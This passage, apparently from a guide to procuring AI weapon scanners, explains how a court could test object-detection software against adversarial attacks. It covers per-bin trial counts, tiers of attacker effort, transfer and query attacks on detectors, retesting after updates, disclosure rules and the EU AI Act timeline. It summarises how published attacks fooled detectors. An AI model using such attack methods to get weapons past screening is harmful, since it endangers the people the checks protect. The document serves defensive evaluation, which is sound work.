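The sweep through viewpoint bins also works for an X-ray scanner, with the item's rotation and tilt in the bag replacing the camera's position, but the number of trials makes it hard to pass. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each of twelve bins would take 12 × 299 = 3,588 trials without a miss, and software with a true miss rate of 0.1% would have only about a 3% chance of passing.

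A looser limit in each bin is more practical. The court could require 93 trials per bin with at most one miss, which supports a miss rate below 5% in that bin. Good software, with a miss rate of 0.1% in every bin, would pass all twelve bins about 95% of the time. For each result within a bin to come from a different weapon, the court would need 93 weapons and would scan each one once per bin, for a total of 1,116 scans.

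The court doesn't have to tighten the limits to account for testing twelve bins, as long as it accepts the software only if every bin passes. Software with one bad bin would have to pass that bin's test by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The report should give the number of trials and misses in each bin for each kind of weapon. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, a set of results from a toolkit for testing models against attacks, has a good layout. Each row names the attack and its settings and gives the detector's results with and without the attack. Missed objects, false detections and wrong labels have separate columns, so the reader can see which of them lowered the mAP. The last column gives the size of the test.

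### Step 4: Test in rising order of effort

So far, the test has covered only people who make no effort to hide their weapons. The court should repeat it with attackers of increasing skill and access.

| Level | What the testers may use |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Weapons packed as an unprepared visitor would carry them |
| Simple deception | Everyday belongings, a few days to practise and no computing |
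| Transferred attack | Objects optimised on other detectors |
| Attack built with queries | The software's answers to a fixed number of attempts |
| Adaptive attack with full access | The model, its defences and as much computing as the budget allows |

The cheaper levels come first because a failure there can spare the court from paying for the rest. If the software misses a fifth of the weapons at the second level, the court can reject it without hiring anyone who understands neural networks. The later levels cannot replace the earlier ones, because software that survives an optimised attack may still fail against a simple trick that the optimisation did not cover.

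Simple tricks also deserve plenty of the budget because real attackers use them. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST guide (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes attacks on ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to check people's identities. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool those checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later got fake driving licences past the service by wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

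Tests of transferred attacks need a control with unoptimised objects, as in the X-Adv simulations. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) shows how a missing control makes results hard to interpret. It tested patches not designed for detectors, alone and combined with ordinary image noise. The Faster R-CNN detector's mAP fell from 36.9% to 33.6% with the patch and to 20.9% with both. The results table has no column for noise alone, so readers can't tell how much the patch contributed to the larger drop. The court's testers should therefore scan each bag three times: with no added object, with an unoptimised object of the same size and material, and with the optimised one. They should also let the bag travel normally, since small movements removed much of X-Adv's effect.

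A test of a query-based attack has to give the tester the same kind and number of answers a real attacker would get. Some attacks use the model's confidence scores, while others need only its final decision. A visitor to the court learns only whether an officer stops the bag, and can't send it through a hundred times in an afternoon. Someone who buys the same scanner and software second-hand can see the scores and scan the bag that often. The court should therefore test attacks that use a small number of yes-or-no answers and attacks that use a large number of scores, and report the results separately. Attackers can also use the answers to train a copy of the model, called a shadow model. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who evaded the email filter of the security company Proofpoint by using what they learned from such a copy.

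Vassilev and colleagues recommend the last level, adaptive attacks, because weak tests have so often made defences look stronger than they were. They cite one group that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 published defences. They also want the inventors of a defence to try to break it themselves. That is a good minimum, but a buyer should pay somebody else to try as well, because an inventor has little reason to keep trying after the first few attacks fail.

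For the invented courthouse software, the results might look like this:

| Level | Trials | Misses | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 628 | 2 | 99.7% |
| Simple deception | 300 | 24 | 92% |
| Unoptimised metal objects (control) | 300 | 27 | 91% |
| Transferred attack | 300 | 45 | 85% |
| Attack built with queries | 300 | 75 | 75% |
| Adaptive attack with full access | 300 | 150 | 50% |

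The vendor's claim is true in the first row, but it is misleading for a court concerned about determined attackers. Based on the control, more than half of the misses in the transferred attack would probably have happened with any similar piece of metal.

The last two rows need more caution than the first. A confidence interval describes how a sample of trials might differ from many more trials of the same kind, so it can't account for a cleverer attack that the testers didn't think of. If the testers find no working attack, the report should state how many people tried, for how long and with how many queries, instead of giving an upper limit on the miss rate.

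### Choosing substitute models for the transferred attack

A court can rarely rely on published results for a similar detector instead of running its own attacks, even though that would save money. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. Researchers use different datasets and define success differently. One attack counts as successful if the detector gives the attacker's chosen wrong label to a box that overlaps the object by more than 30%. Another study counts a detection as correct only if the overlap is above 50% and the confidence is above a threshold that varies between detectors. A success rate of 80% in one paper could easily be a weaker result than 60% in the other.

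Attacks also differ in how they apply ε, the limit on the size of the change. One attack applies it to the change in the final picture, while another applies it to each step of the calculation, so the total change can be much larger. Vassilev and colleagues describe results in this field as "routinely incomparable", and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a survey of more than 100 transfer attacks, found the same lack of common standards in research on classifiers.

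Even a model's name can mislead a buyer, because implementations of the same model can differ widely in robustness. Winter and colleagues ran an older attack, TOG, on two implementations of the detector YOLOv3. Their mAP on clean images was similar, at 78.7% and 75.8%. Under attack, the implementation from TOG's developers scored 1.9%, and the other scored 59.5%. Depending on which result a buyer read, YOLOv3 would seem either useless under attack or fairly sturdy.

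Winter and colleagues then compared four newer attacks under the same conditions, using seven detectors and one set of photographs. These attacks subtly change the whole image. The strongest, OSFD, distorts the features a network relies on most. The next table shows the share of its clean mAP that each detector lost to OSFD, depending on which model the attackers used to build the attack.

| Detector under attack | Backbone | Built on YOLOv3 | Built on Faster R-CNN | Built on Mask R-CNN |
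|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 90.7% | 95.7% | 89.8% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| DINO | Swin | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

DINO did far better than the rest. It is a transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of an image to relate to each other, whereas older detectors mostly apply small filters across the picture. Its resistance seems specific to DINO, or to its combination of parts, rather than common to transformers in general. The paper concludes more broadly that current attacks transfer poorly to transformers, but in its own results DETR, also a transformer-based detector, lost about 90% of its score, and Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone, Swin, lost more than three-quarters.

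DINO also had an easier test than some of the others, because nobody built an attack on it directly. It lost the most when the attackers used Mask R-CNN, the only one of their three models with a Swin backbone. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also found that attacks transferred well between models with the same type of backbone, even when one had many more layers than the other. The court should therefore ask the vendor which backbone its software uses and include a substitute model with the same backbone.

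A single substitute model is not enough, because transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. In *AdvSerial*, patches built on a transformer detector succeeded against YOLO models about 74% of the time, but patches built on YOLO models succeeded against the transformer only 16% to 62% of the time. The YOLO patches succeeded against Faster R-CNN only 4% to 30% of the time, so a tester who used only YOLO as a substitute would have called Faster R-CNN safe.

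Newer attacks are weakening the case for relying on a modern design. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) agrees that most existing attacks transfer poorly to transformers, but attributes this partly to their being designed for older networks, and presents an attack aimed directly at transformers. *Agent-OBJ* (2026), published in November, optimised a 3D object in driving data to fool two detectors at once, one that used camera images and one that combined several sensors. When the researchers replaced the camera detector with DINO, the unchanged object still fooled both DINO and the multi-sensor detector in 53.7% of cases, so DINO failed at least that often.

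None of this predicts how the courthouse software would perform. Winter and colleagues left out physical objects because printing, lighting and camera angles are hard to standardise. They also left out patches, because people can see them and the measures used for subtle image changes don't suit visible ones. *PADetBench* (2024) had already tested physical attacks in simulation, but a visible-light simulation can't replace testing a real bag in an X-ray scanner.

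### Is full access too harsh a test?

Vendors can reasonably object that no visitor to a courthouse has a copy of the model. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, because they need only what a normal user can see. *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* similarly argued that nobody had yet shown a patch attack working in realistic physical conditions without full knowledge of the model.

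Testing with full access to the model can also produce attacks that would never work outside a computer. With such access, Winter and colleagues used an attack called AFOG to reduce DETR's mAP to 13.2%. Resizing the altered images to their original dimensions brought it back up to 66.6%, so a court would have been wrong to reject DETR because of the first score.

An attacker's access to the model can change overnight, while replacing a fleet of scanners takes years. An employee could leak the model, or somebody could buy a machine second-hand, as researchers did with the Secure 1000 body scanner. A good enough substitute model could help an attacker nearly as much as a leaked copy. Testing against an attacker with full access gives the court an estimate of how bad things could then get. A better team might find a stronger attack, but the estimate is much more informative than assuming that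 the model will stay secret.

The court can address both points by using the levels for different decisions. To pass, the system could have to withstand simple deception, transferred attacks and attacks that use a small number of queries, all of which an outsider can carry out today. The court would use the full-access result to decide how carefully the vendor must guard the software and how quickly it must supply a replacement after a leak. The testers should also turn every successful digital attack into a real object and scan it, which would exclude attacks as fragile as AFOG.

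### Step 5: Count repeated attempts

A detection rate describes one attempt, but many attackers can come back. If each try has a 10% chance of success, the tries are independent and failure has no penalty, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 65\%$$

The court can reduce this by making failure costly. Let *p* be the chance that a try succeeds and *q* the chance that a failed try puts an end to the attempts, for example through an arrest or a ban. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability:

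$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

| Chance that a failed try ends the attempts | Success at 1% per try | Success at 10% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% |

Software that detects 99% of weapons therefore gives an attacker who keeps trying even odds of getting a weapon through if officers nearly always let people with a flagged bag walk away. The bottom row is also the closest to a self-checkout, where a failed try usually leads only to a message on the screen.

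Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. A trick that fails because the software recognises one particular knife very well will fail again, but an attacker who changes something after each failure may do better than the formula predicts. The court can measure the chance of success directly by giving each tester ten tries and the feedback a real visitor would get, then reporting the share who succeeded at least once. Twenty testers would give only a rough figure, but it would include the effect of learning from failures, which the formula leaves out.

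### Step 6: Retest after each software update

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on unaltered photographs. Its mAP on clean images was 75.8% before and after, so a routine accuracy check would have missed the change, but its score against one of the attacks rose from 22.0% to 48.7%. Another update could make the software more vulnerable to attack, also without changing its clean score.

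Part of that improvement may have been temporary. Winter and colleagues seem to have tested the retrained detector with attacks built for the original one, and an attacker would build new ones. The court should therefore pay for some new attacks after any retraining. It should also keep the images from its first test and run every new version on them, which takes a few hours.

A retrained detector can also keep the same overall detection rate while missing weapons that the old version found. Comparing the two versions item by item reveals this. If the new misses are all the same type of knife, the court should refuse the update. The contract has to give the court the right to refuse, notice of every change, and a way to go back to the previous version.

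Adversarial training works best against the attacks it covers, so a court that tests an update with such training only against the attacks the vendor trained on will overestimate its robustness. YOLOv3 scored 69.1% against OSFD after training on OSFD images, but 49.4% after training on another strong attack. Training on a mixture of the two gave nearly the full benefit against both and reduced the score on clean images by less than three points.

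### Who should hold the items and the model

An independent laboratory should hold both, and the buyer or a regulator should choose and pay the laboratory. The vendor can help install the scanner and check its settings, but should leave before the test begins. It shouldn't be able to remove bad results from the report, as Evolv allegedly did with the report on its scanner.

Vendors will be reluctant to hand over a model that took years to build. The laboratory can keep it on a computer without a network connection, where the testers submit images and receive scores and gradients but can't copy the model. The court can later use the digital fingerprint from step 1 to check that it bought the version the laboratory tested.

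The laboratory can keep test items secret more easily if it divides them into three groups. It gives the vendor the first group, a few examples of the kinds of weapon to expect. It uses the second group for the test and keeps the third in reserve. Once the vendor has seen an item that its software missed, the laboratory should retire that item, because the vendor may add it to the training data.

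The reserve also helps detect a leak. If the software finds 99% of the knives from the old test but only 90% of similar knives from the reserve, it has probably learned the test items rather than how to recognise knives. Real weapons raise legal and safety problems, so the laboratory should use inert ones where it can and tell the court's officers and the local police about every test in advance.

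### Publishing the results

A regulator could publish the following about the courthouse software without helping anyone to beat it:

- the scanner and software version, who tested them and who paid;
- the detection rate for guns and for knives at each level of effort, with the number of trials;
- the false alarm rate at the same threshold;
- the detection rate in the worst viewpoint bin, without saying which bin it was;
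- the time and the number of queries the attackers had;
- whether the vendor has fixed the weaknesses, and whether anyone has tested the fix.

The published test report should withhold the designs of objects that fooled the system, their positions, the angles at which the system failed, the exact threshold and the list of items. The vendor should get those details first, with a deadline for fixing the problem. If the vendor misses the deadline, the regulator can warn the courts that use the software before telling the public.

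A very low detection rate is the hardest result to publish, because reporting that a detector in daily use finds only half of the weapons in a full-access attack could encourage someone to try. Delaying publication is justified while the courts add officers or a second scanner, but an indefinite delay would leave other buyers to choose the same product without knowing about the result.

### What current guidance and law require

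No single standard yet contains all six steps. NIST's guide comes closest to covering attacks. In it, NIST advises developers to test defences against strong adaptive attacks and to measure accuracy and robustness together, because improving one often reduces the other. But the guide is voluntary, and NIST deliberately doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, so the court would have to choose its own pass mark.

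The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. The first part, ISO (2021), is an overview. The second, ISO (2023), covers formal methods for proving mathematically that a network's output stays correct within stated limits. These methods can produce a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A proof about small changes to pixels would give a court little assurance, because a piece of metal in a bag changes the image far more.

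The third part would be the most useful for step 2 because it deals with statistical methods, but it is still a draft. ISO (2025) sent it out for comment in December 2025 with a warning not to refer to it as an international standard.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it is measured, in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model fail, and the article explicitly mentions adversarial examples. The article doesn't set a detection rate or require outside testing.

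These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the supporting standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Many of the systems in question may never come under Article 15 directly:

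| System | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Airport baggage software | Article 15 does not apply directly, because aviation security has its own rules |
| Weapon detector at a school, court or stadium | Not on the Annex III list unless it also does something listed, such as identifying people by their faces |
| Camera that recognises products at a checkout | Not on the list, with the same exception |

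Annex III of the EU AI Act includes law enforcement and education, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but the Act lists only particular uses within those areas, such as assessing evidence or grading students, and detecting weapons is not one of them. A weapon detector might still qualify as a safety component of a regulated product, since the amended definition covers parts meant to reduce risks to people's health and safety. That would depend on whether the product falls under one of the laws in Annex I and needs an outside assessment, so a buyer should ask the vendor for its legal reasoning in writing.

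For airports, the Act works through aviation law instead. Since 27 July 2026, the European Commission has had to take into account the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, when it writes new technical rules for AI in security equipment. This could eventually bring adversarial testing into European certification, but the public may not be able to tell because the detailed performance standards are secret.

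Even where Article 15 applies, a vendor that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining a detector on new images counts as a significant change, so a buyer who wants a new test after every update will have to require one in the contract.
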